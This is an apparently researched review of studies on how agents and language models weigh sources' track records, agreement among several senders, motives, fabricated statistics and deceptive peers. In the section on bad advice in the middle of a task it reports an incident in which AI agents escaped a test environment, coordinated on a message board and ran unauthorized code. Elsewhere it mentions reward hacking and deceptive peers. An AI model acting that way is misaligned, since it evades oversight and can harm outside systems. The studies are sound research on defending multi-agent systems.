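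Simple counting offers little protection against a seller who earns trust on small sales and then cheats on a large one. Fifty honest sales give a seller an expected reliability of 0.98, whether the items cost $10 or $10,000. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to expensive transactions. If each small sale counted for only a tenth of a normal one, the same fifty sales would give 0.86, but the buyer would still have no evidence of how the seller behaves when a large sum is at stake. *DynaTrust* (2026), a defense against AI agents that turn malicious after behaving well, lets trust grow slowly and collapse quickly. This limits the damage after the first detected betrayal but can't prevent that betrayal.

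Receivers are easier to manipulate when they can't observe results at all. *Theoretical Modeling of Communication Dynamics* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2021) simulated agents that used beta distributions to track one another's honesty but had to estimate it mostly from what other agents said. The agents were suspicious of statements that differed from their own beliefs, so liars told each victim a slightly altered version of what it already believed. Manipulative agents gained reputation while other agents lost it.

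### Whether language models use the record

An accurate track record helps only if the receiver uses it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language-model agents negotiated repeatedly in groups that could include a covert adversary. The agents accurately estimated whom to trust, but without guidance on using those estimates, they did not do significantly better than agents that ignored trust.

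In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a question-answering task and tried to fix it. Their model receives a question, other agents' answers to it, and the same agents' answers to five earlier questions. The earlier answers aren't marked as correct or incorrect, so the model has to judge them itself.

The first experiments used two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, on math and programming questions. Each model had two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer, and then ran two diagnostic tests. In one, the peers swapped roles on the current question, so the one with the perfect record was now wrong. In the other, both peers were wrong. These are the results for Qwen on Math500, a set of math problems:

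| Test | Peers gave only their answers | Peers also showed their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Peers as in training | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| Peers swap roles | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Both peers wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% |

A model that relied on the record would have followed the previously reliable peer to a wrong answer, and its accuracy would have collapsed in the swap test. When the peers showed their reasoning, swapping them changed accuracy by only −5.4 to +2.7 points across both models and both subjects. The models had evidently learned to pick whichever current answer looked better. When they saw only the answers, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in three of four cases, so they may have made some use of the record there. (The percentages fit a test of only 74 questions, in which case 5.4 points would be four questions.)

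The test with two wrong peers shows how much the models depended on others. When Qwen trained and worked without peers, it scored 64.9% on the same problems, higher than it scored with two wrong peers, even when it could read their reasoning and look for mistakes.

### Judging the peers first

Zhou and colleagues' method, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the history and summarizes how reliable each peer has been. In the second, it receives this summary, the current question and the peers' current answers, but not the history.

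The first stage hides the current question because the model could otherwise decide which current answer looked right and then call that peer reliable, without learning anything from the past. Even without training, separating the stages raised Qwen's accuracy on Math500 with reasoning shown from 56.7% to 67.6%.

They then added a second reward. The model had to end the first stage by naming the most reliable peer, and it earned 1 point if it was right and 0 otherwise. The second-stage reward still depended on the final answer. On the same problems, the model scored 86.5% after ordinary one-stage training, 94.6% after two-stage training with a reward only for the final answer, and 100% with the naming reward added. The perfect score is less impressive because one of the two peers was always right, so the model only had to identify that peer and copy it.

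The same reward lowered a one-stage model's accuracy on Math500 from 86.5% to 75.7% with reasoning shown, and from 73.0% to 62.2% without. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, meaning that the model earned the reward without doing what it was for. In training, the reliable peer was also the one with the right current answer, so the model could guess that peer's name from the current round alone. This explains why the model didn't learn to use the history, but it explains the drop in accuracy less clearly.

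### Honest and deceptive peers

The main tests used harder questions and four peers, only one of which was reliable. In the natural setting, the reliable peer was Gemini 3 Flash, the others were much weaker models, and all four tried to answer correctly. In the adversarial setting, one model wrote all four peers' answers. It had the reliable peer argue for the correct answer and the other three confidently defend wrong ones.

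Zhou and colleagues compared their method with models that saw the peers' current answers but no history. The test sets were small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and 40 difficult science questions from GPQA. The table gives accuracy without the history and then with the two-stage method, when peers showed their reasoning and the model had to name the most reliable peer. Only Qwen had special training.

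| Model | Natural, MMLU-Pro | Natural, GPQA | Adversarial, MMLU-Pro | Adversarial, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 78.9% → 84.4% | 82.5% → 77.5% | 78.9% → 90.0% | 62.5% → 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% → 83.3% | 85.0% → 87.5% | 80.0% → 91.1% | 80.0% → 85.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.6% → 86.7% | 92.5% → 92.5% | 82.2% → 87.8% | 87.5% → 90.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% → 85.6% | 92.5% → 85.0% | 87.8% → 98.9% | 87.5% → 95.0% |
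| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.6% → 86.7% | 92.5% → 95.0% | 87.8% → 98.9% | 90.0% → 95.0% |

One question counts for 1.1 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.5 on GPQA, so all but one of the natural differences amount to three questions or fewer. The adversarial gains on MMLU-Pro are more convincing, at five to ten questions per model. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen also beat a Qwen model nearly eight times its size that had no history, 90.0% to 81.1%.

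The natural setting left less room for improvement than the adversarial setting, where the best peer was never wrong. In the natural setting, Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6% on MMLU-Pro and 90% on GPQA, so a model that only copied it could do no better.

The method also depends on how well the model can judge the old answers. In the adversarial setting, the models that Zhou and colleagues checked identified the reliable peer at least 82% of the time on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, the larger models did so at least 85% of the time, but Qwen 3-4B did so only about 50% of the time and Qwen 3-8B about 40%, compared with 25% by chance. The two scores are probably low because a model that can't answer the old questions can't easily tell who answered them correctly. A receiver that learned the true answers afterward, as the buyers in TRAVOS did, would not have this problem.

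### When the trusted peer is wrong

Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap test on models using the two-stage method. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 96.7% to 46.7% when it saw only the peers' answers and wrote a free-form summary of their records. Gemini scored 85.6% without peers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, which suggests it checked the trusted peer's answer against its own knowledge.

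Zhou and colleagues treat the sharp drop as a sign of success because it shows that the models now use the record. The drop also shows the risk of relying on a record, and they acknowledge that an agent could depend too much on a peer that later fails or that an attacker takes over. Five correct answers were enough to earn this much trust, so a deceptive peer could build such a record with little effort.

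Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often trusted peers go wrong. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash would do better with the record than alone as long as the trusted peer was wrong less than about 22% of the time:

(96.7 − 85.6) / (96.7 − 46.7) = 0.22

On GPQA, where the three scores were 95%, 90% and 50%, the limit is only 11%. A peer with five correct answers out of five has an expected error rate of 1/7, or 14%, under the beta formula. Gemini's reliance would therefore be worthwhile on MMLU-Pro but not on GPQA, although 40 questions are too few to estimate the GPQA limit precisely. The calculation also assumes that another peer has the right answer when the trusted one doesn't.

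Zhou and colleagues tried to make the models less dependent by having them answer on their own first and showing them that answer in the second stage. With all four peers wrong on GPQA, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 35% to 55% when it saw only the peers' answers and had to name the most reliable peer. It scored 72.5% on the same test without any history and 90% without any peers. Zhou and colleagues think training will also have to include cases where trusted peers are wrong.

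## What should a receiver make of agreement among several senders?

A receiver can use a sender's track record to estimate how much to trust one of its reports. When several senders agree, the receiver also needs to know how likely they are to be wrong together.

Suppose three advisers, each right 70% of the time, all say that a claim is true. Each "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If the advisers are independent, meaning that one adviser's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, the receiver can multiply the three ratios to get 12.7, which raises its belief from 0.5 to 0.93. If all three copied one source, the receiver has heard only one report, and its belief should rise only to 0.70.

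### Shared sources, shared training and collusion

Advisers can make the same mistakes without copying each other. Language models trained on much the same text, for example, may share misconceptions. Suppose three models share a misconception on 20% of questions, and on the rest each is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each model is right 70% of the time overall, but agreement among the three is only slightly stronger evidence than one model's answer.

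| How the advisers reach their answers | Chance that two of them are both wrong | Belief after three say "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9% | 0.93 |
| With shared misconceptions | 21% | 0.73 |
| By copying one source | 30% | 0.70 |

Each adviser has the same individual record in every row, so a receiver that counts each one's mistakes separately, as in Jøsang and Ismail's formula, can't tell the rows apart. To do so, it has to track how often the advisers are wrong on the same questions.

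Repeated answers from one model are an extreme case of shared training. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026) reports that gpt-3.5-turbo, an old model, solved 72.3% of a set of school math problems in one attempt. Combining six attempts raised this to 78.5%. If the mistakes had been independent, a majority vote among the six would have scored about 87% or more.

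A receiver often can't be sure whether its advisers are independent. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that they all copied one source. If three advisers say "yes", its belief should be 0.87. If ten do, it should be only 0.76, because ten independent advisers of this quality would all say "yes" to a true claim just 3% of the time. The unanimous answer raises the probability of copying from 10% to 80%. If nine say "yes" and one says "no", the receiver can rule out copying, and its belief should be 0.999. (This assumes that either all the advisers copied or none did.)

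Collusion is worse than copying, because colluders will support a claim even if they know it is false. A 10% chance that three advisers have agreed in advance to say "yes" lowers the receiver's belief to 0.77. Collusion is also harder to detect from past errors, since colluders can answer honestly and separately until a claim they care about comes up.

Designers can try to make agreement more informative by giving agents different information. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, did this with a planner, an executor and a diagnoser. The planner remembers failed plans, the diagnoser remembers successful ones, and the executor remembers both. Each agent scores the candidate plans and predicts how the others would score them, and the system favors plans whose scores stay stable. Together with a memory of past discrepancies, this raised success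 rates by an average of 9.75% on six benchmarks. The agents' independence is limited, though, because each predicts the others' scores from its own memory, and different memories wouldn't remove a misconception that the underlying models share.

### Filtering messages in trained teams

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem in teams of neural networks that learn to communicate. They trained six simulated agents to explore a grid, rewarding them for each newly visited cell. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one and trained it while keeping the others fixed.

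The self-interested agent averaged a reward of 104, and its teammates' reward fell from 67 to 46. When it couldn't send messages, it averaged 46 and its teammates 59. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to decode the messages and found that the teammates reported truthfully where they had been, while the self-interested agent did not. It was rewarded only for reaching cells before the others, not for lying. In an environment where the agents didn't compete for cells, its messages made no difference.

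When the teammates resumed training alongside this agent, their reward recovered to 61 and its reward fell to 33. But a team can't prepare this way for a lying agent it hasn't trained with.

Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, designed a filter that defends against lies without needing examples of them. Agents that are close together see much of the same area, so their messages should be consistent. The filter learns how honest messages vary with the senders' positions, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how values at nearby points are related. It then compares hypotheses about which senders are truthful and gives each message a weight between 0 and 1.

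In a classification task with six agents, accuracy was about 75% when all were honest. One adversary that didn't know about the filter lowered accuracy to 50% when the filter was off, but accuracy stayed at 75% when it was on. An adversary that knew every detail of the filter still reduced accuracy to 64%.

Mitchell and colleagues also tried a simpler filter that checked each message separately. An adversary with knowledge of this filter could make each message plausible on its own, and accuracy fell to 54%. Against the same adversary, the filter that compared messages with one another kept accuracy at 74%.

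The comparison works only if the filter allows for enough dishonest senders. With two dishonest senders among eight agents, accuracy was 75% when the filter allowed for two and 58% when it allowed for only one.

### A guarantee against a minority of false messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, proved that a receiver can limit the damage from false messages without identifying them. Their method, the ablated message ensemble, has three steps:

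1. The receiver forms every possible subset of k messages.
2. For each subset, it works out what it would do if it had received only those messages.
3. It takes the action with the most votes, or the median if the actions are numbers.

For numerical actions, the guarantee holds if more than half of the subsets contain no false message. The receiver's action then lies within the range indicated by those subsets, whatever the false messages contain. For example, if those subsets indicate speeds of 40 to 50 miles per hour, the receiver will drive at a speed in that range.

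The number of false messages that the method tolerates depends on the size of the subsets. These are the limits for a receiver that gets eight messages:

| Messages in each subset | Number of subsets | False messages tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 2 |
| 3 | 56 | 1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0 |

The method can therefore tolerate just under half of the messages being false, but only if the receiver considers them one at a time. Larger subsets let the receiver combine more information, and Sun and colleagues found that they improved performance when every message was honest.

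When the receiver chooses among separate actions, such as left and right, the guarantee has a stricter condition. The winning action must get more votes than the number of subsets that contain a false message. If the subsets are pairs and two of eight messages are false, 13 of the 28 pairs contain a false message. If all 13 vote for the same bad action, at least 14 of the 15 honest pairs must agree on a different one. The guarantee is therefore most likely to apply when honest senders have largely the same information.

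In simulations with nine or ten agents that used pairs, one or two false messages hardly affected the receiver's reward. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages.

Later defenses use other kinds of evidence. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) bases its defense on how an agent has seen its neighbors behave. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) criticizes many filters for requiring extra rounds of communication, and replaces the networks' messages with symbolic codes designed to be readable and withstand interference.

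*Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a check over time, which Mitchell and colleagues left out. Its module, Herald, predicts each teammate's next message from earlier ones. It compares the actual message with this prediction and then with the other teammates' messages, giving more weight to those it has already rated as trustworthy. If a message scores too low, Herald discards it and uses a prediction instead.

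Herald works with an existing team without retraining it. In a StarCraft combat simulation, teams with Herald kept 92.1% of their normal win rate when 90% of messages were lost. That figure measures how well Herald replaces missing messages, not how well it detects false ones. Hu and colleagues report that Herald also resists several kinds of tampering, but they trained a separate detector for each kind. Sun and colleagues' guarantee holds for any false messages, as long as there aren't too many.

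### How language models respond to a group

Language models usually have no such filter, so they must themselves evaluate what other agents said. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested how well 11 models do this, using BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Six simulated peers all gave the same answer before the model gave its own. In some tests, the model also saw earlier rounds in which the peers had been consistently right or consistently wrong, without being told which.

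The table shows how often the largest model in each family got a question wrong with peers after getting it right alone.

| Model | Peers wrong, no earlier rounds | Peers wrong now, right before | Peers right now, wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
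| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

The last column is the most surprising, because both the peers and the model's original answer were right. Weng and colleagues count these cases as conformity, but they look more like excessive suspicion. If a model had ignored its discredited peers, it would have kept its own answer, apart from random variation. Some models seem to have treated the peers' support for an answer as evidence against it. Llama 3 70B abandoned 62.3% of its correct answers after only one earlier round and 69.9% after five.

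Some smaller models barely distinguished good advice from bad. With no earlier rounds, Qwen2 7B switched to the correct answer on 98.7% of the questions it had got wrong alone when its peers were right, but it also switched to a wrong answer on 95.3% of the questions it had got right alone when its peers were wrong. Llama 3.1 70B rarely followed its peers in either case, with rates of 12.0% and 9.2%.

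Weng and colleagues found that prompts encouraging independent thinking helped both models they tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. When previously reliable peers were wrong, asking the models to double-check their answers cut Llama's error rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen's from 30.5% to 45.0%. The models' explanations are also an unreliable guide to what influenced them. When asked about answers that had changed to match or oppose the group's, Llama reported being influenced in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen in only 7 of 260.

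These models are all from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones can still make mistakes by following a trusted peer, as Zhou and colleagues found with Gemini 3 Flash.

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built a similar benchmark, KAIROS, with 3,000 questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity. They first recorded each model's own answer, then created peers that either repeated or opposed it. They also varied how often the peers had agreed with the model in earlier rounds, and called this the level of trust.

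The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 14B ended with the right answer when its peers opposed it.

| Model's own answer | Peers' answer | Peers never agreed with it before | Peers always agreed with it before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The wrong option it found most plausible | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Right | The wrong option it found least plausible | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 67.1% | 72.5% |

The model was more likely to accept advice, good or bad, from peers that had agreed with it before, and the effect was larger for bad advice. Peers that had always agreed with it got it to abandon a right answer almost half the time, even when they suggested the option it had rated least likely.

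A peer's agreement with the model is a poor measure of the peer's accuracy. A peer that shares the model's misconceptions will seem reliable even though its support adds little evidence. *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (2026 version) calls this "rapport", which is a better name than "trust".

Song and colleagues also trained five small models by reinforcement learning. With the best method, the models averaged 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers. The benchmark's peers are right only about a third of the time by design, so this drop doesn't show that peers usually do harm. A well-calibrated model would have learned to give these peers little weight.

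### Choosing whom to listen to

Instead of having every agent read every message, a system can select the most useful ones. Gou and Liu's method, DySCo, lets each agent receive messages from only a few others, and chooses them again in every round. It scores each possible link between a sender and a receiver:

value of a link = α × trust in the sender + β × sender's stated confidence + γ × disagreement with the receiver + δ × relevance − η × cost of the message

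The Greek letters are adjustable weights. After each round, DySCo updates its trust in every agent:

new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × (ρ × checker's score + (1 − ρ) × agreement with the majority)

The checker may be a program that tests the answer or another language model that judges the reasoning. At the end, the agents vote, and each vote counts in proportion to the agent's trust score multiplied by its stated confidence.

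Gou and Liu tested DySCo on groups of six gpt-3.5-turbo agents, each receiving at most two messages per round. On the school math problems, DySCo scored 84.3%, compared with 82.0% when every agent read every message, and used about 70% less text. It also gained about two points on logic and common-sense questions. Each test had only 300 questions, so a two-point gain is about six questions, which makes the improvement in accuracy much less clear than the reduction in text.

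DySCo uses the agents' stated confidence both to choose messages and to weight votes, so an overconfident agent gains extra influence at both steps. If all agents are equally trusted, two wrong agents with a confidence of 0.9 outvote three right ones at 0.5, by 1.8 to 1.5. Gou and Liu acknowledge that stated confidence may be badly calibrated and suggest adjusting it to match each agent's past performance or using an external checker.

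### The lone correct dissenter

In DySCo, disagreement makes an agent's message more likely to reach others in the current round, but disagreeing with the majority lowers the trust it receives in later rounds. Suppose a lone dissenter is right, and the checker gives it a score of 1 and everyone else 0. The dissenter earns ρ toward its new trust, while an agent that fully agrees with the majority earns 1 − ρ, so the dissenter earns more only if ρ is more than one half. If the checker makes the same mistake as the majority, the dissenter earns nothing. Gou and Liu warn that minority reasoning may become less visible over time, and suggest adding some links at random or having people review the answers.

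Sun and colleagues' method has a similar drawback. If only one of a receiver's eight teammates can see an obstacle, that teammate's message appears in 7 of the 28 pairs. Even if it determines the vote in all seven, it loses 21 to 7. Larger subsets would increase the influence of any single message, including a liar's.

A rule that only counts messages can't distinguish a lone honest sender from a lone liar. If seven senders say that the road is clear and one says that it is blocked, the messages are the same either way. A receiver that never lets a lone false message change its action must therefore also ignore a lone true one. This can hurt performance even when nobody is lying. When Mitchell and colleagues took the median of the messages in a grid-exploration task, a fully honest team's performance fell to 71% of normal because the median removed most of the useful information.

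A filter that takes the senders' positions into account can be more lenient toward some dissenters. An agent standing next to three others should see much of what they see, so a conflicting report from it is suspicious. An agent on the far side of the grid may be the only one that can see an obstacle, so its report doesn't need to match the other agents' reports.

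## Can language models tell when a source is unreliable or has a motive to mislead?

A language model often knows only what it reads about a source, such as a line saying that a company paid for a recommendation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models are less likely to believe people who have something to gain. The scores are dated because the models are from 2024 and early 2025, but the method still gives a clear standard for how much a motive should matter.

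### The right discount for a motive

The standard comes from a model of rational listening by the psychologist Kerem Oktar, one of the paper's lead authors, and his colleagues. It assumes that speakers weigh the listener's interests against their own:

speaker's reward = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for an altruistic one. The speaker expects the listener to take advice literally and follows the same softmax rule as the buyers in the fruit game, so the speaker is more likely to give advice with higher utility. The listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer the product's quality from the advice.

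Suppose a product is equally likely to bring the buyer a gain of 1 or a loss of 1, and a commission is worth 1 to the speaker. λ is 0.8 for a friend and 0.2 for a stranger, and β is 3.

| Speaker | Recommends a good product | Recommends a bad product | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the product is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, no commission | 92% | 8% | 11.0 | 0.92 |
| Friend, commission | 95% | 14% | 6.7 | 0.87 |
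| Stranger, no commission | 65% | 35% | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| Stranger, commission | 95% | 86% | 1.1 | 0.53 |

The friend's advice is still worth having after the commission, but the stranger's is almost worthless.

Wu and colleagues gave ten language models similar cases about finance, real estate and medicine. The speaker ranged from a stranger to a romantic partner and earned between $0 and $1,000 for the recommendation. Each language model rated the recommended option and, in separate conversations, rated how trustworthy each speaker was and how attractive each payment was. Wu and colleagues put the trust and payment ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the language model's ratings of the option.

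The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models trained to reason at length did worse, with 0.72 for o3-mini, 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself but −0.14 when it advised a user who had received it.

A high correlation shows that a model is consistent, but not that it is well calibrated. The correlation could be close to 1 even if the model overrated every option by the same amount. It could also be close to 1 if the model trusted strangers far too much, because the predictions are based on the model's own trust ratings.

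### Real advertisements

Wu and colleagues then took 300 random sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B for the same kinds of ratings. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised all 12 correlations, eight of them significantly, but the highest was only 0.31. The models also did better on short transcripts than on long ones, which suggests that the extra material distracted them.

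Some of the drop in correlation may come from how the language models were tested. In the simple cases, each model rated all 16 combinations of speaker and payment in one conversation, which made the differences obvious. It rated each advertisement separately. Every advertisement was also paid for, so motives probably varied less, which tends to lower a correlation. Wu and colleagues add that the language models may have been responding to how competent the speakers seemed, which the rational model leaves out.

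### Fabricated statistics

A source with no motive to mislead can still offer bad evidence. In a June 2026 experiment by Pradhan and Goley, models could spot an impossible margin of error in a single report but overlooked it when they combined several sources. The full study included more than a million trials on Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. In each trial, four sources in a workplace chat estimated a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease. In the main comparison, one analyst described a sound method and attached statistics that were either valid or impossible.

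When an analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to the description of the method gave the analyst's estimate more influence on the models. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence, though they should have added none. The models did discount an analyst who used technical terms from a method that didn't suit the task. They seem to have judged whether the method sounded appropriate without checking whether the numbers were possible.

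Some of the fabrications were hard to spot even in isolation. All six models caught the impossible margin of error at least 95% of the time, but they caught the impossible p-value (the chance of so strong a result by luck) in the marketing report only 0% to 23% of the time. That report described an experiment on 14 regions, which can be split into two equal groups in 3,432 ways, so its test can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The report gave 0.00003. The models also criticized every valid report when Pradhan and Goley asked for a review, so their criticism was informative only when it named the actual flaw.

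The five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible margin of error in 12% to 29% of the chats, but still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three quarters of those cases. Sonnet 4.5, for example, called one margin "unrealistically precise" but still decided to give the analysis significant weight.

Pradhan and Goley also tried adding instructions, including a checklist of the exact errors to look for. A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst. They conclude that such instructions produce only blanket skepticism, but their figures for the checklist are more encouraging.

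| Model | Influence of impossible statistics, before and after the checklist | Influence of valid statistics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

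The checklist improved discrimination, widening the gap between valid and impossible statistics for every model. It also made some models more suspicious of everything and others more trusting. In practice, someone would already have to know what was wrong to write such a checklist.

### Knowing a source's record without using it

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested separately whether models can judge sources and whether they use those judgments. In October 2026 they tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two sources disagreed, and one had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the models which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report to support. They then swapped the two records and measured how often the choice of report changed.

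The study doesn't treat either choice as correct, but Jøsang and Ismail's formula gives the two sources expected reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. All else being equal, a receiver should support the source with the better record, so swapping the sources' records should change its choice every time.

| Model | Identified the better record | Changed its choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
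| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

A model that ignored one kind of evidence could rely heavily on another. GPT-5.4 hardly used the records, but its choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether the reports came from separate observations or a single shared one. Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 44 points when only the order of the text changed, which should have made no difference.

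Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how three Qwen models used the same facts. Restating the facts just before the decision raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points for Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 points for Qwen3.6-27B. Organizing the facts by source added little, but a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points for both 27B models. The effect never exceeded 1 point for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, though that model could usually identify the better record.

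Models can also follow a source when told plainly that it is useless. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test in which two reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor. Both models moved toward the hinted answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 25%, which is chance with four options, or as 0%, which means the hinted answer must be wrong.

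### Bad advice in the middle of a task

Working agents must judge sources while pursuing another goal. Robinson and colleagues describe an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and coordinated through an improvised message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm an outside company's real systems. But after another agent wrote "GO" on the board, the first agent treated the message as permission and ran unauthorized code.

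Robinson and colleagues first published their experiments in February 2026 and updated them with newer models in October. The agents had 24 tasks of three kinds: finding a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choosing the best of four online listings when one was a scam, and choosing the code change that fixed a security flaw. A second agent, running on GPT-5, knew the right answer and made suggestions meant either to help or to mislead.

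The six models were Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Without advice, they solved 71% of the tasks on average. The table shows how they did with advice and with two protections that Robinson and colleagues tried.

| Protection | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| A warning that the advice might be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
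| Software that rates the adviser | 67% | 74% |

Being good at a task didn't clearly protect a model from bad advice about it. Across the 18 pairs of model and task type, the correlation between success when working alone and success under malicious advice was 0.28. This is not statistically significant, but 18 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate link. Malicious advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success by 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks. The models could often recognize bad advice when asked about it directly. On a scale from −1 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.54 for the helpful adviser's recommended actions and well below zero for the malicious adviser's.

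The software uses these scores to estimate the probability that the adviser is benevolent, and separately prompts the agent for the choice it would make without advice. The software follows the adviser only if that probability exceeds the agent's own success rate.

This rule is very strict when a task involves a single decision. The estimate starts at 0.5 and can't rise above 0.75 after one piece of advice. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time alone would follow only advice that scored above 0.89, so it would reject the average piece of helpful advice.

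Robinson and colleagues write that the software largely keeps the benefits of good advice, but by their own figures it keeps about 3 of the 20 points gained from that advice. They explain that these models were already good at the tasks and had less to gain from advice than to lose. If malicious advisers made up less than about a third of all advisers, agents would solve more tasks without the software. A user might still prefer to have it, since downloading a virus can do much more harm than missing a bargain.

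### Suspicion in a game of hidden roles

In the party game Avalon, a few players are secretly evil. Players choose teams for missions, and an evil player on a team can secretly make its mission fail. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play 188 games. In most of them, the agents kept notes from earlier games on how each player had behaved and which side they turned out to be on.

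Five agents played 50 games together. The two described most favorably by game 20 got 150 places on approved teams in the next 30 games, while the two described least favorably got 103. Ellawela takes this as evidence that reputations form and have consequences. But roles were assigned at random in every game and all the agents ran on the same model, so a good reputation was no evidence that a player was on the good side in a given game.

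Some of those reputations may have been due to luck. The agents called one player, Alice, "straightforward" 28 times after games where she was good and only once after games where she was evil. A player who happened to draw good roles would therefore look more trustworthy. Some agents noticed the problem, and one warned in game 35 that relying on past games "can be a trap".

Memory could still have helped good players learn how each opponent behaved when lying. In two matched sets of 60 games, evil players won 40 with memory and 48 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Evil players also improved with more reasoning effort. They let early missions succeed, which built trust, in 9 of 12 games at medium or high effort, compared with 27 of 76 other five-player games at low effort.

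Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, used a simplified version of the game Avalon to train a model to detect deception. Their dataset, published that November, contains 5,000 utterances by language models playing 250 games, each with three good players and two evil ones. It covers 37 tactics, such as half-truths and false accusations. After each round, one good player acts as an investigator and writes, for every other player, an innocent and a guilty explanation of their behavior, a level of suspicion, and what they probably believe. The investigator also considers what a player wants others to believe, but only if that player is a strong suspect, which limits the risk of reading a scheme into innocent behavior.

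Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate this reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for naming the evil players. Their best version also learned to label the tactics and was rewarded for suspecting evil players more than good ones. It named exactly the two evil players in 18 of 25 new games, compared with 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also did so in 18 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12.

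The improvement carried over only partly to 20 games between people. The trained model identified more of the deceivers from round to round, but its final answer was exactly right in only 7 games. The untrained model's final answer was exactly right in 4 games with the same prompt and 8 with a different one.

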